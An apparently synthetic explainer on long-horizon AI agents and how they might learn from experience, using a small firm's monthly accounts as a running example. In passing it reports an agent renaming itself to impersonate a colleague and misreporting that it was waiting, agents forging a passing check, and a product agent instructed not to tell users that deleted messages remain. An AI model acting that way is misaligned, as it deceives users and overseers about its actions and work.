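# Agents that learn from their own work and complete long tasks

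## Long tasks, experience and the parts of an agent

An AI agent is a system in which a trained language model chooses actions, such as opening files, searching the web, running programs or sending messages, and ordinary software carries them out. By 2026 several companies were selling agents for work that lasts days or has no fixed end, and promising that these agents would learn the job as they worked. Finishing long tasks and learning from experience are separate abilities, though people often talk about them as one.

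Suppose a small firm that imports bicycle parts has an agent do its monthly accounts. At the end of each month the agent downloads the bank statements, matches payments to invoices, asks colleagues for missing receipts, works out what the firm owes but hasn't been billed for, and sends the finance director a report. The firm's shipping company bills for freight about three weeks after the goods arrive, so the freight bill for March's deliveries comes in April. The agent leaves this freight out of the March accounts, which makes the profit look too high, and the firm's bookkeeper corrects it. Most of what follows is about what happens to that correction.

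### The parts of an agent

The *model* is the trained neural network that produces text and decisions. Given a bank statement and a list of invoices, it can propose a match or request another file, but it cannot open the file itself. The *harness*, the software around the model, does that. It includes the standing instructions, the tools, the memory, and the loop that feeds each result back to the model for the next decision. The model and harness together make up the *agent*. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Work Agents* and add the *workspace*, which is the files, applications, records and other people that the agent deals with. For the accounts agent, the workspace is the ledger, the bank's website and some inboxes, all of which can change while the agent isn't checking them.

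Papers use the word "agent" differently. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses it for the model and its prompting and counts the harness separately. It does so because the same model often completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a result credited to "the agent" may be due to either one.

A model's *weights* are the numbers that training sets. They normally don't change while the model is in use, so the mistake in March doesn't alter them. The *context window* is the text that the model can take into account at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the bookkeeper types her correction into the running conversation, it enters the context window and may improve the model's next answer. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, which means that performance improves because of material in the window, with no change to the weights.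 If the harness saves nothing, the April run starts with the same weights and without the correction, and the agent will probably leave the freight out again.

### What makes a task long

A task can be "long" in at least four ways. The accounts agent may have to read a 400-page manual to find one tax rule, which is a lot of text for a single decision. It may ask the bank for a missing statement and wait two days, doing almost nothing in the meantime. It may have to enter 2,000 paper receipts, which would take a clerk a week, though an error in one entry doesn't affect the others. Or it may have to close the month, where later steps depend on earlier ones. A wrong opening balance makes the matching wrong, then the profit figure, and then affects any decision the director bases on that figure.

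A *long-horizon task* is one whose outcome depends on many connected steps, regardless of how long it runs or how much text it involves. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, define it in nearly the same way, by whether the outcome depends on retaining state, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from errors over repeated interactions. Chen and colleagues instead count the sequential decisions that a task requires. A count is easier to apply, but observers can usually count only the steps an agent took, not the steps the task requires, and repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty. Wang and colleagues also point out that a very long run can consist of simple decisions, as in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs exceed 20 million tokens.

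One of their examples shows how little the length of a run can matter. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and contained 98 actions, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, and they caused the task to fail.

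Human working time is the unit of the *time horizon*, the length of task, in expert hours, that an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate. It measures how demanding a task is for people, but not how many of the steps depend on each other, as the pile of receipts shows.

A large context window doesn't by itself make an agent good at long tasks either. Chen and colleagues treat window size as a property of the model, horizon as a property of the task, and long-term memory as a property of the whole system, and any one of the three can be large while the others are small. The accounts agent could close the month's accounts with a modest window if the harness summarised each finished stage, though a summary might omit a figure that a later stage needs.

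### Learning within a task and learning across tasks

Chen and colleagues distinguish an episode, one complete attempt at a task, from a session, one continuous stretch of interaction. If an agent takes four days to do the March accounts and stops every night, the work is one episode spread over four sessions. Each morning the harness reloads a list of payments that still have no invoice. The agent needs that list to finish March, but the list is no reason to expect the agent to do April's accounts better. Papers on agent memory use "long-term" for information that outlasts either a session or an episode, so a system with "long-term memory" may do no more than resume an unfinished task.

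An agent learns within a task if, on the second day, it discovers that the bank's export puts the month before the day and reads the dates correctly from then on. It learns across tasks if it also reads them correctly on the first day of the next task, in April. An agent that begins each task afresh is *stateless*, and one that carries something over is *stateful*. A stateful agent draws on its *experience*, the record of what it did, what happened and what feedback it received. *Continual learning* is the more ambitious goal of improving through a whole sequence of experiences without losing what was learned earlier. An agent that masters the freight rule in April but has forgotten how to read the dates by June has not met this goal, even though it learned something new.

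Even the within-task kind is not guaranteed. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often agents catch their own mistakes, and Claude, an AI model, did the annotation. Still, the study is a useful warning that information available to a model may not change what the agent does next.

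Remembering and improving can also come apart. If the agent stores the fact that the director wants a two-page report, the April report will suit him better and the books behind it will be exactly as accurate as before. To find out whether experience helped with the accounts themselves, someone has to run April twice, once with the experience from March and once without, and compare the scores. The difference is the *gain*. (There is a wrinkle. The corrected March ledger is still in the workspace, and a stateless agent could open it and work out the freight rule. Anyone making the comparison has to decide whether that counts as carrying experience over.)

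The boundary between tasks is a choice. Xu and colleagues distinguish work that ends at delivery from responsibilities that stay open through later events and feedback. "Prepare the March accounts" is the first kind, and "keep our books" is the second. A standing responsibility may never have a clear point where one task stops and the next begins, so an agent has to learn while it still has older obligations to meet.

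### Where experience can stay

The bookkeeper's correction could end up in any of five places.

| Place | The freight lesson in that place | What a change costs | What undoing it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | Her sentence in the running conversation | Typing the sentence | Starting a new conversation |
| Notes | A line in a file: "estimate freight on goods already received" | A few words, plus a way to find them at the right moment | Deleting the line and any copies |
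| Skills and programs | A written procedure, or a script that lists deliveries and estimates their freight | Writing and testing | Removing the file and checking what else relies on it |
| The harness's own code | A rule that holds back the report until the freight check has run | Programming, then retesting the other jobs that the harness handles | Restoring the earlier version |
| Weights | Small shifts in a great many numbers | A training run, then tests that other abilities survived | Returning to an earlier copy, which also discards whatever else that training added |

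*Artifacts* are the notes, skill files and programs that an agent saves for later runs. Wang (2026) writes in *What Makes an Agent Self-Evolving?* that artifacts let an agent get better at its job without a new model. Changes to the harness can have the same effect.

Each place fails in its own way. Models use material in the middle of a long context less reliably than material near the ends, so a correction can be in the window and have no effect. Stored experience goes stale, or one item interferes with another. If the firm switches to a shipping company that bills on delivery, the old note will lead the agent to book the freight twice. Chen and colleagues also cite a test in which reliability fell as irrelevant sessions accumulated around the useful one, well before the store was full.

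Storing lessons in the weights raises a different difficulty, because a vendor usually serves many customers with one set of weights, and a rule about this firm's freight is wrong for most of them. One common way to change weights is *reinforcement learning*, training that adjusts them to make rewarded behaviour more likely. SEAM, one of the systems in Chen and colleagues' survey, instead leaves the main model frozen and stores experience in the parameters of a small trained module beside it. A vendor could in principle keep one such module per customer and discard any that became faulty, though a single lesson would be as hard to pick out of a module as out of any other network.

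Undoing what an agent learned does not undo what it did. Deleting a bad note, for example, does not recall the report that went to the director. Rolling the whole agent back to a saved state can make matters worse. Wang and colleagues warn that under current frameworks, a restored agent may repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. They judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failures they examined. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

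### Early experiments and the agents of 2026

Two systems from 2023, neither of which changed the model's weights, set the pattern for agents that reuse their own experience. In *Reflexion*, by Shinn and colleagues, the model wrote a short account of what went wrong after a failed attempt, and the harness put that account into the context window for the next attempt at the same task. The results therefore concern retrying a task more than doing new work. *Voyager*, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played the video game Minecraft. Whenever one of its programs worked, the harness saved the program in a library so that later programs could call it. The researchers then moved the agent and its library into a new game world, which is a closer test of whether past experience helps with new work.

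Other work from that year dealt with storage. Generative Agents simulated characters in a small town. It kept a dated record of their observations, retrieved entries by recency, importance and relevance, and occasionally had the model draw general conclusions from them. MemGPT treated the context window like a computer's working memory and an outside store like its disk, and moved text between the two as needed.

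Similar ideas reached the general public in September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) presented a personal agent that runs on its own machine in Meta's cloud, keeps working after the user closes the app, and acts on details the user mentioned only once, such as a friend's dietary restrictions. TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) examined the agent's internal instructions and reported that Muse updates its pages on the user and the user's contacts every hour and reviews the day's conversations every night. Users can read these files. One example in the instructions reads, "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Such notes are a form of experience, but they hold more knowledge about a person than skill at a job. Meta's launch post doesn't measure whether Muse's work improves with use.

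The instructions also direct Muse agents to pass on "shared lessons" after removing names and other identifying details. Meta told TIME that it uses these lessons to improve the product as a whole and does not pass them directly from one user's machine to another's. Users can opt out of having their interactions train Meta's models, so the interactions of those who don't may also shape the weights of a later model.

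OpenAI announced its own agents, Dots, on September 29. According to the Japanese edition of the announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), a dot has its own cloud computer, learns continuously from feedback, and picks up the user's preferences, way of thinking and standard of work. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dots* (2026) describes a memory that takes in corrections and later applies the format and criteria the user has expressed. A dot also carries context between channels, so a user can start a project in ChatGPT and continue it in Slack, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s Dots explained* reports. On December 2, OpenAI opened Dots to Plus subscribers. Its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises them for "ongoing responsibilities", the kind of open-ended work Xu and colleagues describe.

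Even for notes, which look like the easiest kind of experience to inspect and delete, how much a user can see or remove depends on the product. A Muse user can tell the agent to forget something, but TIME found that the original message may stay in the chat and that the agent is instructed not to mention this. Similarly, an OpenAI help page says that deleting a saved memory from ChatGPT's general memory feature stops its future use but leaves mentions of it in past conversations. The feature now also revises its own notes in the background, and OpenAI acknowledges that the summary page may not show everything it retains, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own*.

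Developers and researchers disagree about where a lesson like the freight one should be stored. Some think it doesn't need to be stored separately, because a model with broad enough training and a long enough context window could read the firm's old ledgers and work out the rule each time. Others want the model's weights to be updated during deployment, so that the model itself becomes more skilled. A third group would leave the weights alone and save the lesson in notes, skills and tools that people can read and remove. Still others would limit how much any agent may change after its developer has tested it, because each change makes the test results a less reliable guide to how the agent behaves in use. The choice depends on three disputed questions: how far agents get on long tasks without earlier experience, whether experience makes them better at new tasks, and how to measure an agent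 whose competence changes while people are relying on it.

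## Why long tasks and learning from experience are pursued together

Developers tend to market the two abilities as one. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI Frontier* (2026), which launched a platform for running agents inside companies, describes how firms bring on new staff, with onboarding, institutional knowledge and feedback, and concludes that "AI coworkers need the same things". Researchers also link the two abilities. *Toward Continually Improving Long-Horizon Agents*, a talk at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, has an abstract that opens by stating that long-horizon agents need to remember useful experience and use it to behave better later.

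"Need" is ambiguous. It could mean that agents can't finish long tasks unless they have learned from earlier ones (*necessity*), or only that learning helps them finish more tasks or finish them more cheaply (*help*). Or the idea may be that both abilities draw on the same skills, so a developer who trains one gets some of the other (*shared skills*). If necessity is true, developers must build agents that learn before any agent can complete long tasks. If only help is true, learning is one of several possible improvements, and a buyer can compare its price with that of a better model or a second attempt. Shared skills could be true even if no agent ever carried notes from one task to the next.

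### Small errors over many steps

The most common argument is that learning makes an agent more reliable. A long task has many steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result, so each step has to be very reliable. An agent that learns from its mistakes will get more steps right, so it can finish longer tasks.

If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, an agent completes all *N* steps with probability *p* to the power *N*. At 99% per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The number of steps it completes half the time is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*), which is 69 at 99% and 138 at 99.5%, so halving the failure rate roughly doubles the length. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make AI progress look slower than it is. A lesson that raised success on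 every step from 99% to 99.5% would hardly show on a one-step test, but it would double the length of task the agent completes half the time.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, put the same idea in terms of time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) uses data from METR, a research organisation that gives agents software and research tasks and records how long human experts take to do them. It proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. Under this model, the success rate falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

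The model also relates horizons at different success rates: the horizon at success rate *p* is ln(*p*)/ln(*q*) times the horizon at success rate *q*. The 80% horizon should therefore be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in the data, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered this ratio of about a quarter close enough to the predicted third, given the noise.

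A constant failure rate would be strange for something that reasons, because an agent two hours into a job would be just as likely to fail in the next minute as one that had just started. Whatever it had learned along the way would be doing it no net good. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on twelve-hour tasks, which is far more often than a constant failure rate would imply.

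Agents' failure rates turned out to fall as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull curve, which has an extra parameter, *k*, for how the failure rate changes over a task. A *k* of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower *k* means a falling one. Every agent's *k* was below 1. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), which puts *k* at about 0.6 for the typical agent and about 0.37 for people. The table applies those values to three imaginary workers with the same 50% horizon.

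| Length of task | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Typical agent (*k* = 0.6) | People (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of the horizon | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Ten times the horizon | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

It is tempting to read the falling rate as a sign that agents learn as they go. That may be part of it, but there is a duller explanation, which Ord had already raised in a footnote to the first essay. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, the agent fails the hard ones early, and the survivors are mostly easy. The average failure rate then falls even if the rate within each task is constant. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives some reason to take this seriously. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded at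 about a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% success rate is thus only partly a matter of luck on the day. (The curves are also poorly pinned down at the extremes. Hamilton found that METR's own logistic curve fits about as well as the Weibull, yet Ord notes that the two differ by a factor of twenty on the 99% horizon.)

Errors are not independent within a single run either. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used step-by-step labels of agent runs and found that, in software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. This clustering makes further errors more likely once a run has gone wrong, but for a given average error rate it also leaves more runs with no errors. The two probabilities imply a long-run error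 rate of about 4.8% of steps. At that rate, about 25% of 28-step runs would have no errors if errors occurred independently, compared with about 43% when they cluster.

Agents can also recover from a first error. The software agents in that study overlooked their own mistakes in 76% of cases and still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages revealed what they had missed. Agents doing general computer work usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time, because they got little feedback on whether a repair had worked.

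Multiplying the success rates of individual steps can therefore greatly underestimate how often models complete long tasks. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on jobs that string together up to 20 requests for data or changes in simulated business software. If success on each part were independent of the others, models would be expected to complete 41% of the longest chains. They completed 74%, after the researchers excluded groups of chains that included ones no model ever passed. Some of that gap comes from the grading, which checks only the last part and the earlier parts it relies on. The rest probably arises because a model that handles the start of a job tends to handle the end.

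The value of learning from a failure depends on whether the failure would happen again. If closing the month takes the accounts agent 100 steps, it might get each of 99 steps right 99.9% of the time but handle the freight correctly only 10% of the time, because it doesn't know about the late bills. Its average success rate per step is 99%, from which the simple formula predicts a 37% chance of closing the books correctly. The actual chance is 9%. If the bookkeeper's correction raises the success rate on the freight step alone to 95%, the chance of closing the books correctly rises to 86%. Such a correction helps much more than a small improvement at every step, but no lesson will help with a slip that was pure chance.

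Recurring failures may be common. On the longest chains in the study by Wan and colleagues, 169 of 219 failed runs put the software into the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of those 169 came from two of the nine simulated businesses. One saved lesson about each of these two businesses might have prevented many of the failures, though nobody tried this. The reliability argument is therefore good support for the claim that learning from experience helps agents complete long tasks, but it doesn't show that such learning is necessary, because a better model or a more informative test suite can also make steps more reliable.

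### Notes that outlast a task

When a task produces more text than a context window holds, the harness has to save information elsewhere and reload it later to finish the task. The same mechanism lets a later run read what an earlier run saved, so an agent built for long tasks apparently has most of what it needs to learn from experience.

Long tasks do require saved state. METR's example of a multi-hour task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems, which make sense only to someone who knows what has been tried. An agent that lost track of its attempts would keep repeating them. This is the strongest support for *necessity*, but it concerns only learning within a task, since the agent could discard its record of attempts once the bug was fixed.

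An agent can store the list of unmatched payments and the freight rule in the same file, but only the rule will be useful in April. Somebody or something has to decide what to write down, and a good choice for finishing one task can be a poor one for starting the next. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which harnesses that compressed a long conversation dropped safety constraints given at the start, because the constraints had not yet been relevant to the work. A lesson that won't matter until next month seems likely to be dropped for the same reason.

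Saving everything doesn't solve the problem. Sinha and colleagues found that models become more likely to make mistakes when their context contains their own earlier mistakes. This was also true of larger models, although letting a model reason before it answered reduced the effect. A complete log of March that includes the freight error might therefore make the agent's work in April worse unless the correction is recorded with the error. Some breakdowns have little to do with storage. Chen and colleagues report that in the simulated vending business mentioned earlier, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed into a loop from which it rarely recovered. They found no clear connection between these collapses and the context window filling up.

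The saved-state argument modestly supports *shared skills*. Completing long tasks and learning from experience use the same storage, and both require judgement about what to keep. But the developer still has to teach the agent, or program the harness, to make that judgement for tasks the agent hasn't yet been given.

### Knowing the workplace

A different argument begins with what ordinary jobs require:

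- Much valuable work depends on knowledge of a particular workplace.
- People acquire that knowledge mostly by working there.
- An agent that starts every task afresh never acquires it.
- So agents have to learn from experience before they can do such work well.

METR deliberately makes its test tasks self-contained, so they don't require knowledge of a particular project. It suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project. A small experiment in METR's first paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), suggests how large the difference can be. On five real issues from an internal code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. Three AI models succeeded on those issues about as often as their other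 results predicted when METR measured task length by the contractors' time. If the same ratios held elsewhere, a two-hour time horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of work for someone who knows the project.

Five issues at one organisation are weak evidence, and the maintainers may have differed from the contractors in more than familiarity. The other figure people quote, that employees take six months or more to become net productive, has even less support. Dwarkesh Patel (2026) repeats this common remark in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* but gives no measurement. Still, hardly anyone who has changed jobs will doubt the first premise.

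The weak point of this reasoning is that it generalizes from people to agents. In a comment on METR's results, Samuel Albanie argued that new staff take so long to settle in partly because they read slowly. A model can read thousands of emails, chat threads and old code changes very quickly, and it lacks local knowledge mainly because nobody has given it access. He calls this unused material a "context overhang" and expects agents to get at least most of the benefit of onboarding once firms hand it over, though he acknowledges that access raises security problems. OpenAI's platform supports both access and learning from experience. It connects an agent to a company's databases and internal applications, and a separate feature lets the agent build up memories from its past work.

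Albanie's reply is strong for anything that somebody has written down. The freight rule is an intermediate case, since no document states it but the dates in the ledger imply it. Other facts may not be in any file. Perhaps one supplier writes "shipped" when it means "will ship next week", and the firm's buyer has always known this. An agent can learn it by making a mistake or by being corrected, and both are experience, so *necessity* looks right for facts of this kind.

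But it applies as much to a two-minute email to that supplier as to the monthly accounts, because a short task can need as much local knowledge as a long one. Albanie also claims that many of the long tasks worth paying for happen to need a lot of context, which would connect length with learning. That seems plausible for bookkeeping and less so for, say, proving a theorem. The new-hire comparison links learning to jobs rather than to task length. An agent could complete very long self-contained tasks and still never know more about the firms that use it than a brilliant contractor knows on the first morning.

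### What a long task can teach

Long tasks may in turn make learning possible. An agent can't learn from a decision until it sees the result, and many results arrive late. The bill for March's freight, for example, comes in April. An agent on a long task is still working when such results arrive, so it can learn things that a short test couldn't show it. Patel makes a similar argument, writing that the most valuable information for a model appears only in deployment, where it learns what an organisation really does and which mistakes the model tends to make there.

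But long tasks are also hard to learn from. Patel himself points out that the result of building a business or fighting a court case may take months to arrive, and nobody can rerun it a thousand times to see which action made the difference. A hundred one-hour jobs can give an agent a hundred results to learn from, while a single hundred-hour job may give it only one, and credit for that result must somehow be divided among hundreds of decisions. Chen and colleagues found the same complaint throughout the research they surveyed, that developers learn less from a simple pass or fail as tasks get longer.

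Tracing a failure to its cause is hard even with the full log. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the error typically entered 18% of the way through and became visible about two-thirds of the run's length later. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in long runs, and the best found it in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. In 84% of failed runs, the last step looked correct on its own. Some agents had also faked a result, for instance by forging a passing check. An agent that recorded such a run as a success would learn the wrong lesson from it.

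Long tasks can still supply useful feedback if something in the system can identify which part of the run the feedback applies to. The same researchers trained a small model called Scout on human-checked labels, and it located mistakes better than far larger models did. When Scout chose among several attempts by an agent, the success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 82% to 90%.

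Learning to use that feedback might itself improve an agent's performance on long work, which is another case of *shared skills*. *AREX-2* (2026), from the AREX Team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, makes the most direct case for this. When an agent keeps revising one solution, the paper reasons, its total improvement is roughly the average gain in a productive round multiplied by the number of rounds that stay productive. The paper attributes the gain to a skill it calls reflection, and the number of rounds to one it calls long-horizon execution. Because the two factors multiply, an agent that is weak in either skill won't improve its solution much, even if it reflects well or can keep working for days.

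To train both, they collected runs in which an agent spent hours on a machine-learning or programming problem. They kept the failed attempts in the text but trained the model only on the decisions that made progress, including those that helped it recover from setbacks. The resulting 27-billion-parameter model won a medal in 82% of the machine-learning competitions in MLE-bench Lite, compared with 73% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also beat their earlier models on four sets of research and general-assistant tasks, although they had added no new research examples to the training data.

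That transfer is encouraging, but the earlier models had 4 billion and 122 billion parameters, so the comparison mixes the effect of the new data with that of a different starting model. A more basic limit is that "self-improvement" here means making better use of more rounds on one task. The results suggest that working for a long time and learning within a task go together, but an agent trained this way would still begin April without the bookkeeper's correction.

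### One without the other

*Necessity* is not true in general, because an agent can finish a very long task without having learned from earlier ones. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that did this. It solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, each depending on the position left by the last, and made every move correctly. For each move, its harness made a fresh call to an unchanged model and supplied only the information needed for that move. The harness discarded malformed answers and kept sampling until one answer was ahead of every other by a set number of votes.

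This works because of the voting. If the right answer has probability *p* and there is a single wrong alternative, the right one wins by a margin of *k* votes with probability *p*ᵏ/(*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ). When *p* is 99%, the whole puzzle comes out right about a third of the time with a margin of three and about 99% of the time with a margin of four. Occasional extra votes thus provide the reliability that was expected to come from experience in the reliability argument.

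MAKER's voting works only under rather special conditions. The researchers knew in advance what counted as a step, and the correct move had to be the model's most likely answer at each one. Where a model is usually wrong, voting makes it wrong almost every time. For example, if the accounts agent is asked a hundred times whether March is complete, most of its answers will leave out the freight. MAKER shows that a system can remove chance errors over a very large number of steps without learning from past tasks, but this result does not apply to errors caused by missing knowledge.

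Evidence from less artificial work supports the same conclusion. A METR staff member writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that agents have produced a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take people weeks or months, though the results were imperfect. Such projects have unusually clear specifications. An agent building a compiler can learn what it needs from published standards and tests, without asking a colleague about local practices. METR also measures time horizons using independent runs, so agents that pass its long tasks do so without experience of earlier attempts.

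An agent can just as easily learn from experience without doing long tasks. Suppose the import firm uses an agent only to sort incoming invoices, which takes about a minute each. Someone points out that one supplier's credit notes look like bills, and the agent files them correctly from then on. It might improve all year without attempting a long task. It would also find out within the day whether each decision was right, which for the reasons above could make sorting invoices a better task to learn from than closing the accounts.

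Learning from experience is necessary for some long tasks, though fewer than the slogans imply. These tasks depend on facts that nobody has written down and that the agent can't discover during the task soon enough to use. Keeping one firm's books for several years may well be such a task.

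## The case that broader training and longer context are enough

Storing the freight lesson may be unnecessary if a good enough model can work it out from the old ledgers each time. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, defended a general version of this idea in Patel's February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and that in-context learning lets it pick up the particulars of a job much as people do, only "a little weaker and a little short term". He thought the two together "may just be enough" to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. He wasn't certain, and Anthropic was also working on models that learn on the job, but he expected to get most of the way without them.

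Amodei bases his case for training on early language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of text, largely fiction, and didn't generalise well to other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect performing a crude linear regression on numbers it had never seen. He expects reinforcement learning to follow the same path, from mathematics contests through code to many other kinds of task. If he is right, a lab that builds a practice copy of Slack is mainly adding variety to the training, so that the model learns to use unfamiliar software, rather than teaching it Slack in particular.

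The case for longer context rests mostly on how much text a model can hold in its context window. Amodei points out that a person would need days or weeks to read a million words, whereas a model can take in a million tokens at once. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel extends the optimists' argument before attacking it. On this view, if employees need six months to become useful, the window should be made long enough to hold six months of work. If a million tokens covers one working week, six months needs about 26 million. Amodei considers this an engineering problem, mainly one of fitting the model's stored calculations for every earlier token into the chips' memory. Patel was less sure, because windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and, by his account, had then stayed in roughly that range.

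Amodei also said that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, seldom complain that it hasn't worked at their company for a year. He thinks this is because it can read the whole codebase into its context. Patel replied that few other jobs have such a complete record of past work. He had used models to pick clips from his interviews, and they did a passable job, but he couldn't help them improve as he could an employee. Amodei answered that a future model would read the history of edits, look at how the audience reacted and question the staff. He guessed that this was one to three years away.

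### Training across many environments

An environment, in reinforcement learning, consists of a task, a private copy of the files and software it involves, and a program that scores the result. For the accounts agent it might be an invented firm with a bank, a ledger, some suppliers and a known correct profit for March. Developers usually begin by having the model imitate good examples, as *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) notes, so that it succeeds at least some of the time. The training then repeats a cycle:

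1. The model makes several attempts at the same task, each in a fresh copy of the environment.
2. The scoring program marks each attempt, often with just a 1 or a 0.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the choices made in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely.

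If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts for +0.75 and each failure for −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. With a success rate of *p*, the chance of this is *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸, which is under 1% when *p* is one half and 92% when *p* is one in a hundred. Developers therefore look for tasks of medium difficulty. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a recipe called FrogNano that mostly aims for an estimated success rate of 50% and generates new tasks as the model improves.

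This version of the cycle gives every choice in a successful attempt the same credit, because it doesn't identify which step made the attempt succeed. Useful habits win out only because they turn up more often in successes, over a great many attempts. This is why variety matters so much to Amodei's argument. If a thousand invented firms all received their freight bills three weeks late, the model could learn to expect that delay. If the firms differ in how they handle freight, rent and tax, no single rule works for all of them, but checking which costs haven't arrived yet does. The model would learn that habit in training and get the specific rule from the real firm's ledger.

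### Compaction

A long enough job will fill any context window, but *compaction* lets the work continue. When the remaining space falls below a set amount, the harness prompts the model to summarise the goal, what it has done, what it has found, which errors remain and what to do next. The harness then starts a new context with the original instructions, this summary and the last one or two exchanges in full. It can repeat this as often as needed. According to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max was the company's first model trained for compaction, and in internal tests it worked on single tasks for more than 24 hours. OpenAI didn't say what those tasks were.

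Compaction loses information, and *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) measured how much this hurts performance. It tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with either a 128,000-token window or a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions, so the total budget was about the same. The table shows the percentage the model got right on research questions, which it answered by searching a set of documents, and on real problems in software projects.

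| Training | Research, full history | Research, compacted | Software, full history | Software, compacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 49.2 | 40.7 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.8 | 58.2 | 55.5 | 46.8 |
| RECAP | – | 62.8 | – | 51.1 |

RECAP gives each summary its own reward, in addition to its share of the reward for the final pass or fail. The researchers reason that a good summary should leave the model acting as it would have with the full history. For each token the model writes after a compaction, they compare the probabilities it assigns with only the summary to those it assigns with the full history. The larger the total difference, the lower the summary's reward. The training also pushes the model's later actions towards what it would have done with the full history.

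Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, use a simpler method, in which the summaries and the actions share the final reward. They first showed that summaries matter. Changing only the model that wrote them moved the same agent's success rate on software problems between 49.0% and 55.5%. After training, a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, solved 66.4% with compaction, up from 59.8%. A copy trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no compaction solved 64.0%, but this comparison was uneven because the compacted runs could use up to 320,000 tokens in total. In the more even comparison by Jiang and colleagues, the full history did better.

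Both methods reward a summary only for its effect on the current task, so once the accounts agent has closed March, it gets no reward for having kept the freight rule for April.

### Learning from long records of revision

In its new training, *AREX-2*, the Beijing model that learned from hours-long records of work, imitated a teacher agent and used no reinforcement learning. The AREX team built the practice tasks from code repositories and programming-contest sites. They kept a task only if a known good solution ran correctly and a simple first attempt scored well below it, which left room for improvement. They then selected the teacher's records by final score and by whether the teacher had followed the rules.

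The resulting model kept improving for longer than its rivals. On Frontier-CS, a set of 188 open-ended programming problems, its average score was 54.4 after one hour, 65.9 after two and 70.7 after five. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stopped improving after two hours, at 44.7. The agents in that test saw a score after each submission. *AREX-2* also improved on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web-research questions, where it received no feedback on whether its answers were right. Its accuracy there rose from 65% with an average of 47 turns to 84% with an average of 143.

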